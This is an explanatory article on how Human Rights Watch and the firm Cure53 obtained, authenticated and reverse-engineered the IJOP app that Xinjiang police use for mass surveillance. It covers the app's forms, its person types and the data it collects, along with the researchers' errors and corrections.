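# How Human Rights Watch obtained and reverse-engineered Xinjiang's IJOP police app

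## What was the IJOP app, and how did Human Rights Watch obtain and authenticate it?

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP, 一体化联合作战平台) is a computer system that police in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, use to gather data about residents and pick out some of them for investigation. Police and other officials use the IJOP app, which runs on Android phones, to send data to the system and receive tasks from it. In early 2018 the New York-based organisation Human Rights Watch (HRW) obtained a copy of the app. HRW reverse-engineered the copy and published its findings in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

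Some 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. In May 2014 the Chinese government began a "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism" there, and the campaign became much harsher after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party secretary in August 2016. The authorities say they are pursuing terrorists, but HRW found that they pursued anyone they suspected of political disloyalty. It cites estimates that they were holding up to one million people in "political education" camps without charge or trial. Since 2014 the authorities have also sent some 200,000 officials from government agencies, state companies and public institutions to visit residents at home and report on them. Many of these officials use the app, as do the police.

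Human Rights Watch (HRW) first described the IJOP in *China* (2018), a news release of 26 February that year. The release drew on interviews, official reports and procurement notices that the Xinjiang police had posted since August 2016. HRW used the notices to identify many of the system's inputs, including surveillance cameras (some with facial recognition), "wifi sniffers" that record the identifying addresses of phones and computers, and number plates and identity card numbers from checkpoints. According to official reports, the system also took in vehicle ownership, health, family planning, banking and legal records. A businessman from Urumqi, the regional capital, showed HRW a form that officials had made him fill in for the IJOP in 2017, with questions about how often he prayed and where he had travelled.

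HRW also had accounts from two people who said they had watched the system's computer interface produce lists of people for the police to round up. But it knew very little about how the IJOP got from the data it collected to those lists. A village work team had mentioned in an August 2017 post that the IJOP flagged villagers who let their phone service lapse for no good reason, but few official texts were even that specific. The app's menus and forms bear on what else made a person suspicious.

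HRW had known for some time that officials used phones for this work. The official reports behind the 2018 release mention mobile apps for home visits, and according to Dawn's *China using personal data as repression tool in Xinjiang*, sources inside the region had described both the computer and the mobile interface to HRW. Officials use the app on their phones mainly to record personal information, to report people, vehicles, objects and events they find suspicious, and to carry out "investigative missions", which are checks the system assigns to them. Police in Xinjiang have also put other apps on the phones of residents and travellers to scan their files, and press coverage sometimes confuses these with the IJOP app. *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “BXAQ” 03.2019* (2019), by Cure53, the Berlin security company that also examined the IJOP app for HRW, describes the IJOP app as a reporting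 tool for police that does no scanning.

### What a copy of an app contains

An Android app is distributed as a single package file, called an APK. The file contains everything a phone needs to install the app, including the compiled program, the screen layouts, the menu text, and a digital signature from whoever built it. The programmers wrote the app in a language people can read, and a compiler turned it into instructions for the phone. Decompiling reverses that step and produces readable code that approximates the original. The fragments printed in Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP” 12.2018* (2018) include informative original names such as "WifiDetector" alongside placeholders such as "localObject1", which the decompiler supplied because it had no original name to restore. HRW never had the developer's own files, so when it writes of the app's "source code", it means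 this reconstruction.

Human Rights Watch also had no access to the IJOP's servers, which hold the data and run the analysis behind each alert. The phone only displays the alert and sends back a form. For example, Human Rights Watch could establish that officials receive an alert when somebody uses a phone registered to another person, and could read what they must then record. It could not tell how the system detects the mismatch, and it called the central system "largely a black box". The app's code is therefore good evidence of what the system's designers wanted officials to ask and which answers they could choose from, but poor evidence of the rule that triggers an alert and no evidence of how many people the alerts concerned.

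### Where the copy came from

HRW has described only briefly how it got the app. In its May 2019 news release, HRW wrote that the app "at the time was publicly available". The fullest account comes from Maya Wang, the senior China researcher who found it. In *China's 'Big Brother' App* (2019), an interview on HRW's website, Wang explained that the app was open to the public while HRW was looking for information about the IJOP, "so we downloaded it". On this account, HRW got the file without a leak or a break-in.

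According to BuzzFeed News' *Here's How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*, the app disappeared from app stores in 2018, after HRW had downloaded it, but the article doesn't name a store. The file could also plausibly have come from an unprotected download server. Cure53's BXAQ report quotes a memo from the Open Technology Fund, a US-funded body that supports work against internet censorship and surveillance. The memo places the BXAQ app, the IJOP app and a third app called JingWang on the same server, and researchers working for the Open Technology Fund had downloaded JingWang in 2017 by following the link in a QR code. But the memo does not concern HRW's copy, and HRW has not named the store or server it used.

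HRW says it began reverse engineering the app in January 2018, so it must have had the file by then. The version it examined, 2.1.2.7762, is dated 20 November 2017, so it was about two months old at that point, perhaps less. HRW therefore already had the app when it published its first account of the IJOP in February 2018, though that account doesn't mention a copy.

### Who examined it

Wang passed the file to HRW's director of information security, Seamus Tuohy, who guided the reverse engineering. The first results were text strings, the Chinese phrases stored in the app. Wang could make out "religious atmosphere", "package delivery" and something about arrest, but the phrases meant little without the screens they appeared on. HRW then disassembled the app and did an initial review of its features. Greg Walton, an independent specialist in cyber security and surveillance in China, volunteered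 technical advice throughout and commented on an early draft. A second outside reviewer, who asked HRW to withhold their name, did the same.

Late in 2018 HRW brought in an outside firm, Cure53, and the Open Technology Fund paid for the work. Cure53 spent ten days on the app in late November, not counting preparation and writing up, and dated its report 6 December 2018. It worked from the APK and the earlier material that HRW supplied, largely by answering HRW's questions one at a time over a shared chat channel. The two sides needed each other because Cure53's analysts could not read Chinese and Wang could not read code. Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App to Spy on Uyghurs* reports that HRW worked with Cure53 for 14 months, but that is about the length of HRW's whole project, from January 2018 to February 2019, and greatly overstates Cure53's share. HRW did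 most of the interpretation itself, which matters wherever a finding depends on what a Chinese phrase means in Xinjiang.

On 11 February 2019, HRW wrote to the chairmen of the two companies it had linked to the system: China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned military contractor, and Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering Company (HBFEC). It asked them to confirm that they had supplied the IJOP and the app, and to explain how the system identified "problematic" people. HRW requested an answer by 4 March. Neither company replied, and HRW published its report on 2 May 2019.

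### Whether the copy was genuine

Because the file came from the open internet, it could have been a forgery or a trial version that no official ever used. HRW had to show both who made the app and that officials in Xinjiang used it. Its evidence about the maker is much stronger than its evidence of official use.

The app contains the notice "Copyright © 2014-2016 HBFEC", and the commands that Cure53 printed include its internal package name, "com.hbfec.xjoneproject". On their own, these details are weak evidence of the app's origin, since anyone can type a company's name into a program, but investigators can use them as leads.

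The digital certificate is much better evidence. A developer signs an Android package with a secret key, and the package carries a certificate with the matching public key and, usually, a name. No authority has to verify that name. The JingWang app's certificate, which the Open Technology Fund researchers printed in full, lists "Landa" as both holder and issuer, so the signer vouched for itself. If HRW had only read HBFEC's name in the certificate, it would have had little more than another label.

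Human Rights Watch found a second app, which HBFEC had officially released, on a Chinese government website and compared the two apps' certificates. It reports that they matched. (Wang says in the interview that the "signatures" matched, but two different apps do not share a signature. The 2019 report uses the more exact word, "certificate".) Anyone can copy a certificate, but only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature for it. If the signature on the IJOP package was valid, both apps came from the same key holder, and a forger would have needed to steal HBFEC's key.

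A valid signature would also show that nobody had altered the contents after signing. When the JingWang researchers ran the standard check on their package, they found one text file that no longer matched the signature. HRW does not mention running this check on the IJOP app, though it would have been routine for the people involved. Its account of the certificate match also omits the second app's name and the certificate's fingerprint, the short code that would let an outsider repeat the comparison, so readers have to take HRW's word for the result. Even if the match is right, it identifies the signer but doesn't show who used the app.

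One of the app's main components also suggests that HBFEC made the app. Officials send messages and make calls through AcroPhone, a "unified communication system" that both HBFEC and CETC list among their products on their websites. This is not proof, because a company can license such a component to others. AcroPhone may also explain why the copyright notice starts in 2014, although the app's code dates its first version to December 2016. CETC's product page for the communication system dates from March 2014, and HBFEC may well have built the police app on top of an older product and kept the old notice.

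The procurement notices name the IJOP's supplier as Xinjiang Lianhai Cangzhi, a wholly owned subsidiary of CETC. CETC also founded HBFEC, the app's maker, and owned all of it until 2017, when it sold the company to GCI Science & Technology but kept a stake of nearly 40 percent through two of its research institutes. The platform and the app therefore came from sister companies for most of the app's early life, which makes HBFEC a likely developer of an IJOP app. This evidence is circumstantial, and HRW cites no contract under which HBFEC was to build the app. The version HRW examined also dates from 2017, so CETC may no longer have wholly owned HBFEC when HBFEC released that version.

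HRW relied partly on Chinese official sources to show that officials used the app, since the evidence above does not establish this. A Communist Party office in Karakax County reported a training session on "the IJOP app" on 24 February 2017, and Qinghe County announced one for its home-visit teams that August. Both dates are consistent with a first version in December 2016. The posts establish that officials used an app of that name, but they cannot show that it was the same program as HRW's file.

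Human Rights Watch (HRW) relied on a single anonymous witness to identify its file as the IJOP app. The man was familiar with the app and recognised it from HRW's screenshots. HRW had interviewed and quoted him for its February 2018 release, before it had any screenshots to show him. His recognition is the most direct evidence that HRW's copy corresponds to something in use in Xinjiang, though HRW does not record which screens he saw or what he said about them. He could vouch for how the app looked, but hardly for the parts that exist only as code, such as the list of 36 person types, whose page the researchers were unable to display.

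Some support for the app's authenticity came after publication, when Megvii, the owner of the facial recognition service Face++, objected to what Human Rights Watch (HRW) had written about its role. HRW reports in the corrected web version of *China's Algorithms of Repression* that Megvii checked its access logs and concluded that the Face++ account in the app's code was never actively used. According to HRW, Megvii disputed the use of the account but did not suggest that the account or the app was fabricated.

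Together, the evidence makes a forgery very unlikely. It is weaker evidence that officials carried version 2.1.2.7762, because neither the witness who recognised an app nor the county notices that name one give a version number.

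## How did the researchers read the app without logging in?

The IJOP app requires an account on the police servers, and HRW had no username or password. HRW also chose not to connect to those servers, so its copy of the app never displayed a real alert or a real person's record. In an interview that Human Rights Watch (2019) published with its report, Maya Wang called this "a passive investigation".

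According to Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP” 12.2018* (2018), its team avoided any "noisy" behaviour that might alert the people who maintained the app or its servers. As a precaution, the team passed the app's internet traffic through a program that displayed it, and then through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, according to *Chinese Police & CloudPets* (2019), former Cure53 team lead Abraham Aranguren's slides for a security conference in Vienna. An app may try to reach its server as soon as it starts, even if nobody logs in, and Tor would have kept such an attempt from revealing the team's address.

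### From the package file to the screens

In an Android app, the code behind a screen is called an activity. Officials must log in to reach most of the IJOP app's activities, but the APK contains all of them. Unless the developer marks an activity as "exported", only the app itself can open it. Cure53 got around this restriction in six steps.

1. The team unpacked the APK with apktool, a free program that recovers an app's layouts, text and settings in editable form. It also worked from a decompiled version of the program in Java, a programming language.
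2. It ran the file of Chinese menu text through Google Translate, which produced what Aranguren calls a "Broken-English app version". It kept a Chinese version too.
3. It marked every activity as exported.
4. It rebuilt the package, signed it and installed it.
5. It opened activities one at a time, by typing a command that contained the activity's name.
6. It traced each screen through the decompiled code to find out what data the screen sends or receives.

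Android will not install an unsigned package, and Cure53 did not have HBFEC's signing key, so the rebuilt app must have carried a different signature from the original. HRW's published screenshots, in Chinese and in English translation, very probably come from these modified copies. Cure53's changes to the language and access settings should not affect the fields on a form, but checking a screenshot properly would require the original file.

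When an official submits a form, the app puts the answers into a message and gives each one a name, such as "phone" or "leaveReason". Cure53 traced the data by searching the decompiled files for the lines that add entries to this message. For the form about people who have stayed abroad too long, Cure53 found entries for the travel details and contacts that the official types in, and for the official's own identity and location, which the form does not display.

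The code also shows what data the app can receive. On one screen, an official sees details fetched from the server about a person who has left the area. The code that receives this record can hold 25 data fields, but the screen displays only seven, including the person's name, address, phone number and "track". The other fields include the name, identity card number and photograph of a "visitor", but the field names don't make the visitor's role clear.

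### Who asked and who answered

In its questions to Cure53, HRW usually named an activity and said what it thought the Chinese term meant. Cure53 then opened the relevant screen and looked in the code. For example, HRW explained that an "overdue person" was someone who had stayed abroad, and that it had already documented the authorities punishing people for this. Cure53 confirmed that the app tracks such people but found no data on punishment, which it thought officials probably handled outside the app.

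Aranguren writes that Cure53's team did not know "how (politically) bad" the information on a screen was, and HRW asked for a working version of the app that it could explore itself. Cure53 supplied the two modified packages, a list of commands for opening the activities, and instructions for taking screenshots. HRW also asked for a sketch of how the important screens connected. Cure53 instead wrote a guide to finding out which activity opens which, so that HRW could build a diagram.

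HRW could not work out some of the app's terms from the code or a dictionary. The app refers to followers of "the Six Lines", a phrase new to HRW. In the Human Rights Watch interview, Wang says an informant explained that it referred to religious scholars whom the authorities considered threatening. Another term, 野阿吉, combines the character for "wild" with the Mandarin word for the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. HRW knew from interviews and official documents that the government bans any Hajj it has not organised, and so read the term as "unofficial Hajj".

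### A phone that has gone "off-grid"

The form for missing phones shows how much the method could reveal when everything worked. It is named MissPhoneTrailFeedbackActivity in the code, and it is the feedback form for an alert about a phone number that the system has lost track of. HRW told Cure53 that the form concerned someone who had "suddenly stopped using their phone".

Cure53 opened the form by typing the command. According to Human Rights Watch, the official uses a drop-down menu to record why the phone went off-grid, then notes whether the person seems suspicious and whether the case needs further investigation.

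The activity relies on a separate piece of code that holds the answers while the official fills in the form. This code contains a function called "submit", which first checks the form. If it finds no problem, it displays a message that the app is uploading and copies the answers into a data class called MissPhoneTrailResEntity for sending to the server. A data class is a template for a record, with a named slot for each piece of information but no information of its own. Cure53 found 19 slots in this one and extracted their names.

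About ten of these appear to hold the official's answers, such as the reason for the missing trail, a telephone number, and whether and why the police should check the case. Four identify the official and the official's organisation. Two look like reference numbers, one of which probably links the answer to the original alert. The other three are latitude, longitude and a description of the location, none of which has a visible box on the form. The "submit" function fills in the longitude automatically. The app therefore sends information about the official as well as the resident, and a supervisor could in principle use the location to check that a visit took place.

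This is strong evidence of what the phone would send, because Cure53 could trace the data from an on-screen form to named fields in an outgoing message.

### Screens that came up blank or crashed

Other screens did not work without a login. PeerPersonnelListActivity, which is meant to list the people travelling with someone an official is checking, came up blank. Cure53 found that this screen only displays entries that the previous screen passes to it, and the team had opened it directly. The screens listing vehicles and software tools crashed the app because no user had logged in.

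Most of these lists had a matching activity with "Add" in its name, a form for creating a single entry. These forms did open, so Cure53 used them to see what an entry contained. It then searched the code for where the app opens the list and extracted the data fields from there. For travelling companions, it found fields for each person's name, identity card number and phone number, as well as for the official's location, the date of a return, and an arrest. The search picks up every field in a file, though, so it cannot distinguish the list's fields from those of the larger form around it.

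The researchers found much less information about AntiRefluxActivity, which had an empty screen and no companion form. The code showed that one menu item appears only for officials with "Passport Manager" privileges, and that the screen updates when the server sends a notification. HRW had to infer the purpose from names. "Anti-reflux" is an official term for preventing people from returning from abroad, and it recurs in documents of the Strike Hard Campaign. HRW also found the name "PassportWarnActivity" in the code. Other missions with "warn" in their names send officials to look into irregularities, so HRW concluded that this one concerns irregularities in a person's passport or immigration status. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based only on names and a comparison with other missions, and HRW says the details of the task are unclear.

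### Lists, tables and sample text

Drop-down lists were especially useful because the developers had to write out every option in advance, and the app stores the options even when the screen that displays them will not open. For unusual electricity use, the official sees an alert with dates and meter readings, then chooses a reason from a list. The reasons include that the person has bought new household electronics, is renovating, is a farmer, or owns cutting tools or other equipment with no reasonable domestic use. The official can also choose "other" or report that the person is suspicious because there is "no explanation".

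The options can also hint at what data the central system lacked. One option for explaining a missing trail is that the person or vehicle has left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch notes that a system connected to its counterparts elsewhere in China would presumably have had this information already. The list for missing identity cards includes criminal detention and "political education", so by the same logic the IJOP may not have had reliable records of who was in Xinjiang's own camps. Both inferences are uncertain, because a developer may have listed every reason that came to mind.

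A list called "network_tool" has 51 entries. About 30 are messaging and social apps, including WhatsApp, Viber, Telegram, Skype, Line and iMessage. Most of the rest are virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's traffic and can get round censorship, and one is a Chinese payment service, Payeco. IPSec, L2TP and PPTP are technical standards that VPNs use, not apps. Although the list's name is neutral, Human Rights Watch calls the tools "suspicious" because officials must record them, with account numbers, when they investigate someone, and because part of the code that uses the list is labelled "problem survey".

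The 36 person types come from a data collection page that the researchers could never display. Officials choose from these types when they collect information on the street, in political education camps, or from people registering for travel abroad. The table below groups the types by subject, which the app does not do.

| Subject | Person types, after the translation by Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|
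| Religion | Unofficial imam; went on Hajj without state authorisation; follower of "the Six Lines", or a follower's follower; shares or receives "Wahhabism"; collected money or materials for mosques "with enthusiasm" |
| Sentences, detention and security files | Released from a security-related sentence, and family; released after a sentence for the July 2009 Urumqi riots, and family; given a minor sentence in the Strike Hard Campaign, later converted to community corrections; subjected to political education; in categories 3, 4 or 5 of the police's National Security Unit |
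| Links to other people | Relative of someone sentenced to death, shot dead or killed by their own explosives; linked to clues in a case; linked to people on the run; linked to people abroad; linked to people under special watch |
| Travel and moving house | Returned from abroad; registered to travel abroad; hid a passport from home-visit officials; suddenly came back to their home town after a long absence; suddenly sold everything and moved; moved out of the area; moved into the area |
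| Home life and conduct | Avoids neighbours, seldom uses the front door and acts suspiciously; had more children than allowed; knows welding and how to make explosives; refuses state benefits or official activities without apparent reason; household size differs from the number reported |
| Electricity | Household uses an abnormal amount; flagged for using an abnormal amount; meter number missing from home-visit data |
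| Phones, cards and vehicles | Gave up smartphones; off-grid since January 2016 without registering this; does not match their identity card; does not match their phone; does not match their car |
| Remainder | Other |

Ten of these types correspond to alerts the IJOP sends to officials, such as the mismatches, the moves in and out of an area, and the four types that begin with "linked to". Others, such as avoiding the neighbours, depend on what somebody notices at a person's home. The list seems to combine the system's own alerts with the results of home visits, which would explain why abnormal electricity use appears twice.

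The app also keeps a small database on the phone, and the code includes the command that creates each table. The PERSON_INFO table has 48 columns, including height, blood type, religion, "religious atmosphere", political status, person type, destination country, reason for leaving, and what appears to be a reason for re-education. The command specifies whether each column holds text or a whole number. Religious atmosphere, political status and blood type are whole numbers, which suggests that users choose them from a numbered menu instead of typing them.

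A table can show what information the app could store, but not who supplied it. Cure53 found no activity that used the columns for religious atmosphere or re-education, and thought headquarters probably sent this data to the phone. HRW concluded from the code of the undisplayed page that officials had to collect people's religious and political status themselves.

When a screen did open, Cure53 used its design to infer which way the data flowed. As a rule of thumb, it took active input boxes with "save" and "submit" buttons as a sign of something an official starts, and fixed text as probably coming from headquarters. Some screens contain both. For instance, a facial recognition warning includes an identity check that the official can confirm, so Cure53 concluded that headquarters sends the alert and the official sends back the confirmation.

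The developers had also left two sample texts in the code. One describes a suspicious person called Zhang San, a stock Chinese name like John Doe, who keeps appearing in "inappropriate locations" and displays strong religiousness. The other is dated September 2017, two months before the version HRW examined, and instructs an official to find out whether a man named Maimaiti Muhemuti still lives in Urumqi and to look into his family. The texts show what the developers thought a typical mission would look like, though neither records a real investigation. They also show that visible piety was among the first examples of suspicious behaviour the developers thought of.

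### The three functions of the app

Human Rights Watch divides the app's main work into data collection, report filing and investigative missions. It took these names from the app's "leader supervision" screen, which gives superiors an overview of the tasks their subordinates have completed. The division therefore reflects how the developers organised the officials' work, and HRW could assign the screens it had recovered to these parts.

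An official collecting data first selects the circumstances from a menu: visiting a home, working on the street, working in a political education camp, registering people for travel abroad, or recording Xinjiang residents who live elsewhere in China. A sixth option, for foreigners entering Xinjiang, is missing from the screenshot because only users with administrative rights can see it. HRW found it in the code. The official then enters the person's details, from height to political affiliation.

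HRW could display most of the pages for filing reports. On these pages, an official writes a description, records the location and any identifying number, and can attach photographs or audio recordings.

An investigative mission starts when the central system sends an official an alert. The official investigates, then sends back a feedback form with a judgement on whether the police should look further. The off-grid phone and the unusual electricity bill are both investigative missions. HRW displayed many of the alerts but had to reconstruct several of the feedback forms from code, including those for vehicles that had gone off-grid and for drivers who did not match the registered owner of their car.

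## How certain were the inferences, and which readings were wrong?

HRW and Cure53 could interpret some parts of the app from a working screen and traceable code, but had little more than a name to go on for others. Cure53 tried to record this difference in evidence by giving each of its 24 findings one of four grades.

| Grade | Cure53's definition, in short | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | The code and the screen clearly indicate a human rights violation | 3 |
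| Evident | The code strongly suggests a violation | 1 |
| Assumed | There are indications of a violation, but the wider context is unknown | 15 |
| Unclear | The research did not confirm the initial suspicion | 5 |

Cure53 writes in its introduction that it proved four cases of clear human rights violations, and it leaves the other twenty for HRW to evaluate. Only three items are graded "Proven", so Cure53 presumably also counted the one graded "Evident".

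Each grade combines a judgement about what the code does with a judgement about whether that violates somebody's rights. Cure53 measured violations against the European Convention on Human Rights, to which China is not a party. It also wrote that, as a technical team, it took no part in final judgements on legal, social or political grounds, which is hard to reconcile with grading a violation "Proven". HRW left the grades out of its own report and based its legal case on Chinese law and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified.

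The grades are therefore a poor guide to how sure Cure53 was about the app itself. For the electricity form, graded "Proven", the team displayed the screen but only "assumes" that a task from headquarters prompts the official's report. It also suggested that the form might have an innocent purpose, such as finding indoor cannabis farms or cryptocurrency mining. The missing-phone form was graded only "Assumed", although the technical evidence for it was better, because Cure53 followed the official's answers from the screen into the outgoing message.

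Another "Proven" item concerns reports about explosive materials and tools. Cure53 captions this screen and the electricity form with the same activity name, so two of the three "Proven" items probably describe one screen. HRW's published translation of the electricity form mentions cutting tools but not explosives. Explosives appear only as an example in HRW's question to Cure53. A form for reporting explosives would also hardly violate anyone's rights in itself.

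Cure53's explanation of the Wi-Fi code was less certain. The app records the name, encryption method and location of nearby wireless networks. Cure53 assumed that the purpose was to map the region's networks, perhaps to break into weakly secured ones. But Android gives encryption details to any app that scans for Wi-Fi, so the developers may have recorded them only because they stored the whole scan result. Human Rights Watch kept Cure53's tentative wording in its published text and added that it did not know how officials used the function or its data.

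### The Face++ correction

The only correction Human Rights Watch (HRW) has printed in the report concerns Face++, Megvii's facial recognition service. HRW originally said that the app used Face++ to check a person's face against an identity photo, or to compare the pictures on two documents. It added in a footnote that companies must buy a licence to use Face++ in an app. HRW also named Face++ among the companies it urged to make sure their business did not support the Strike Hard Campaign.

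On 1 May 2019, the day before publication, Megvii told HRW that it had no relationship with the IJOP. HRW says it included this statement in the report, but the PDF edition with the original wording lacks it, so it may have appeared only in the web version. In a Bloomberg story reprinted by the Macau Daily Times, Megvii added that it did not know why its technology was in the app, and that HRW had not given it the full report beforehand. Megvii did have a contract to license Face++ to CETC, the former owner of the app's maker, for e-government services such as paying bills. That could explain how the code reached the app's programmers, but nobody has confirmed it.

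Megvii contacted HRW again on 27 May, after its check of the access logs found no active use of the Face++ account. HRW corrected the report in two stages. The South China Morning Post's *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war* quotes an interim note, in which HRW admitted that its original wording "did not precisely convey our analysis at that time". HRW wrote that the developers might have left the code in the app without deploying it, and it reached no conclusion about Megvii's role. In early June, HRW published the final correction, stating that the Face++ code was part of the log-in function and was inoperable.

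The corrected text separates two features that the original had treated as one. HRW still reports that the app can compare faces with identity photos, but no longer attributes this to Face++. The Face++ code was for logging in, so it would have checked the faces of officials, not residents. HRW also removed the name Face++ from its recommendations, but maintained that they applied to any company providing public security technology in Xinjiang.

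The error had spread by then. ABC News had repeated it in *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens* (Ordonez and Jung, 2019). According to a note on the story, ABC amended it on 6 June. A PDF on HRW's website still had the original wording in July 2025.

Two press accounts of the correction, Bloomberg's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* and Dai's *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang*, credit HRW with finding that nobody had actively used the code. Human Rights Watch's *Corrections* attributes that claim to Megvii, which relied on its own logs, and confirms only that the code was inoperable. The difference matters because an analyst can sometimes tell from an app that code cannot run, but needs the server's records to know whether anyone ever used an account. Megvii also had a strong interest in the answer,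 since the US government was reportedly considering adding it to a trade blacklist.

Programmers routinely build apps from ready-made components and leave parts of those components unused, so finding code in an app is only weak evidence that anybody uses it. An analyst should at least check whether another part of the app calls the code, but even if one does, the feature may be switched off.

### Misleading names

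HRW had found a piece of code called SearchBookContents, with slots for a query and a book's ISBN, and asked whether officials could scan books and look them up in a database of banned titles. Cure53 found nothing in the app that used this code. The code's full name includes "google.zxing", and ZXing is a free library for reading barcodes. The file also sits inside a component that, judging by its name, reads bank cards. The book search most likely came with the barcode reader, and HBFEC's programmers never used it. HRW left it out of its report.

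HRW's knowledge of Xinjiang sometimes misled it. HRW knew that the police looked for people who owned certain tools, such as ones for sharpening things, so it asked about a screen called ToolsListActivity. The "tools" turned out to be software installed on a phone.

The name SuspiciousPhoneActivity seems to have misled both HRW and Cure53. HRW guessed that it concerned people who suddenly stopped using their phones, and Cure53 concluded that the app was tracking "phone activity". But "activity" is only the Android term for a screen. This screen lists entries, each with an ID card number, a phone number and a reason for suspicion, and officials reach it from a form about a vehicle. In its published report, HRW describes the screen as a check for suspicious software on the phones of people in that vehicle.

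Cure53 misread the code for that vehicle form, which is in a folder called "radio_car", and reported that the app's tracking "extends to cars' radios". HRW suspected that "radio" meant "matched", because it sometimes appeared where the Chinese text had 比中 ("matched"), the word for a person or vehicle that the system has picked out. Cure53 found two uses of the Chinese term on another screen, could not work out their context, and graded the question "Unclear".

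The data fields support HRW. The table below compares some of the fields Cure53 extracted from the "radio car" code with the questions on the feedback form for matched vehicles, as HRW later described that form. Neither organisation published this comparison.

| Fields in the "radio car" code | Questions on HRW's "matched vehicles" form |
|---|---|
| driverId, driverPhone | What are the driver's identity card and phone numbers? |
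| isDriverConsis, driverConsDetail | Is the driver the registered owner, and if not, why? |
| isForbiddenObj | Is there contraband in the vehicle? |
| isNeedSecondcheck, noNeedCheckedReason | Does the vehicle need another check, and if not, why? |
| isPhoneSus, susDescription | Is there suspicious software on the phones? |

None of the fields in the code describes a radio. The evidence is even stronger for the "radio personnel" screen, which Cure53 found stores the record it receives in a data class called MatchPerWarnEntity. The class's fields include a match type, a similarity score and a phone's identifying numbers, which fits HRW's account of checkpoints that match people by their identity cards, phones or faces. It is unclear why the developers wrote "radio", but it may be a misspelling of "ratio", which the character 比 can also mean.

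Cure53 had extracted the right fields under the wrong label, and HRW's published report uses "matched" throughout. Field lists seem much more reliable than names, at least when they include enough fields to show what a form is for.

### Things the researchers did not find

HRW knew that the authorities treated a Uyghur's links to any of 26 "sensitive" countries, including Turkey and Indonesia, as grounds for detention. Neither HRW nor Cure53 could find the countries in the app, and Cure53 suggested that the app might refer to them by internal codes. A simpler possibility is that the app didn't need a list of countries. On the form about people who have stayed abroad too long, the official types the destination into a text box, and the central system could compare the answer with its own list. The missing names are therefore very weak evidence about whether the IJOP used such a list.

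One argument about terrorism has a similar problem. HRW concluded that gathering information to counter genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system, and noted that only one page of the app seemed to use the word "terrorism". But HRW also reports that a menu on another page lists "violent terrorism audio-visuals" among the things an official might find on a phone. HRW may have searched for the full Chinese word and missed an abbreviation. The conclusion doesn't depend on this count, because it rests mainly on how many of the listed behaviours have no clear connection with terrorism.

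### The 51 tools and "religious atmosphere"

HRW made a larger inference when it wrote that the app "labels the use of 51 network tools as suspicious", since the list has a neutral name. Cure53's one "Evident" item also concerns this list, but Cure53 was more careful about the details. It thought that a report of someone's software might lead headquarters to raise a red flag, but it could not tell from the code what happened to the report.

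The evidence is better for some tools than for others. HRW had told Cure53 about a shorter list of nine items of "unlawful software". HRW's published report includes what seems to be the same list, with eight entries, among them WhatsApp, Viber and Line, on a form connected with Operation 913, a crackdown on phone content. All eight are also among the 51. Another menu in the app lists a VPN as an example of "suspicious content". The app's own wording therefore supports HRW's description of the VPNs, and probably of the eight tools on the shorter list. For Skype or iMessage, HRW's only evidence is that officials had to record them when investigating someone. That suggests official interest, and quite possibly suspicion, but the app does not label them suspicious.

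The disagreement over "religious atmosphere" is harder to settle. Cure53 thought headquarters supplied this information, while HRW pointed to the undisplayed page where officials enter a person's "religious and political status".

HRW's reading fits the app's database better. The table with the "religious atmosphere" column also has columns for person type, destination country and reason for leaving, which match other information that HRW says officials enter on that page. It would be odd if headquarters filled in only the religious columns. Cure53 may also have missed a connection, because the developers write column names in capitals but use mixed case elsewhere, and Cure53 doesn't record which spelling it searched for.

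Even so, "religious status" may not mean "religious atmosphere". The table has a separate column for the name of a religion, and the page might ask only for that. Human Rights Watch's *How Mass Surveillance Works in Xinjiang, China* (2019), a short summary for general readers, lists "religious atmosphere" among the information the app gathers, without qualification. It would have been fairer to say that the app probably gathers it. The summary's claims about blood type and political affiliation are much better supported, since Cure53 displayed the boxes for both.

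### One version and no server

The researchers had only one version of an app that was changing quickly. Cure53 printed part of a function called "updateDatabaseTo40", which changes the app's database on the phone. If the developers numbered their updates in order, they had revised the database about forty times, although the app's first version was less than a year old. Some of those revisions may date from an older product that HBFEC reused. This update adds a column to the "radio car" table and deletes other tables, including those for electricity checks and "problem" families. The developers may have dropped those features or moved the data elsewhere. A reader who saw only the table names could easily think they described the current app.

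The lack of live data matters especially for the orders on what to do with matched people. HRW found three such orders in the code: collect information, hold for interrogation, or arrest immediately. Cure53 thought headquarters chose the order, though officials might be able to edit it.

Cure53 also printed the code that checks this form. If the section on immediate arrest is visible and the official has not ticked the arrest box, the app displays a message asking the official to report that the arrest has happened. On the missing-phone form, an error message at the same point in the check prevents the upload. An official with an arrest order therefore probably could not submit the arrest section's form without confirming an arrest.

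This is strong evidence about the form, but it doesn't show how often the order came up or what happened to the people concerned. Some officials may have ticked the box just to get rid of the task.

### Simple rules or complex analysis?

Human Rights Watch could not see the central system, but inferred that much of the IJOP "appears to function as simple conditional statements". For example, if the person driving a car is not its registered owner, an official must investigate. HRW said it did not know how far the central system used big data algorithms, but thought the system might be less sophisticated than the authorities claimed. If so, it would be more modest than the program CETC announced in March 2016, which was meant to predict terrorism from people's everyday behaviour.

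Several alerts support the inference. The app's categories of "problematic" people include relatives of those who left the country three days ago, and of those who have been away for 30 days, half a year or a year. A computer needs only a date to apply these limits. It can find a mismatch at a petrol station just by comparing the car's registered owner with the person buying the fuel.

Other alerts could involve more complex analysis. The app receives meter readings for "unusual" electricity use, but no definition of "unusual". Human Rights Watch cites an article by researchers affiliated with CETC and the Xinjiang police on using electricity consumption to predict how threatening a person is. The app also has fields for the number and length of a person's contacts with others, which are used in alerts about their links, but Cure53 reported no threshold at which a link becomes suspicious.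 Facial recognition needs more than an if-then rule to produce its similarity score, although a simple rule could decide which scores trigger an alert.

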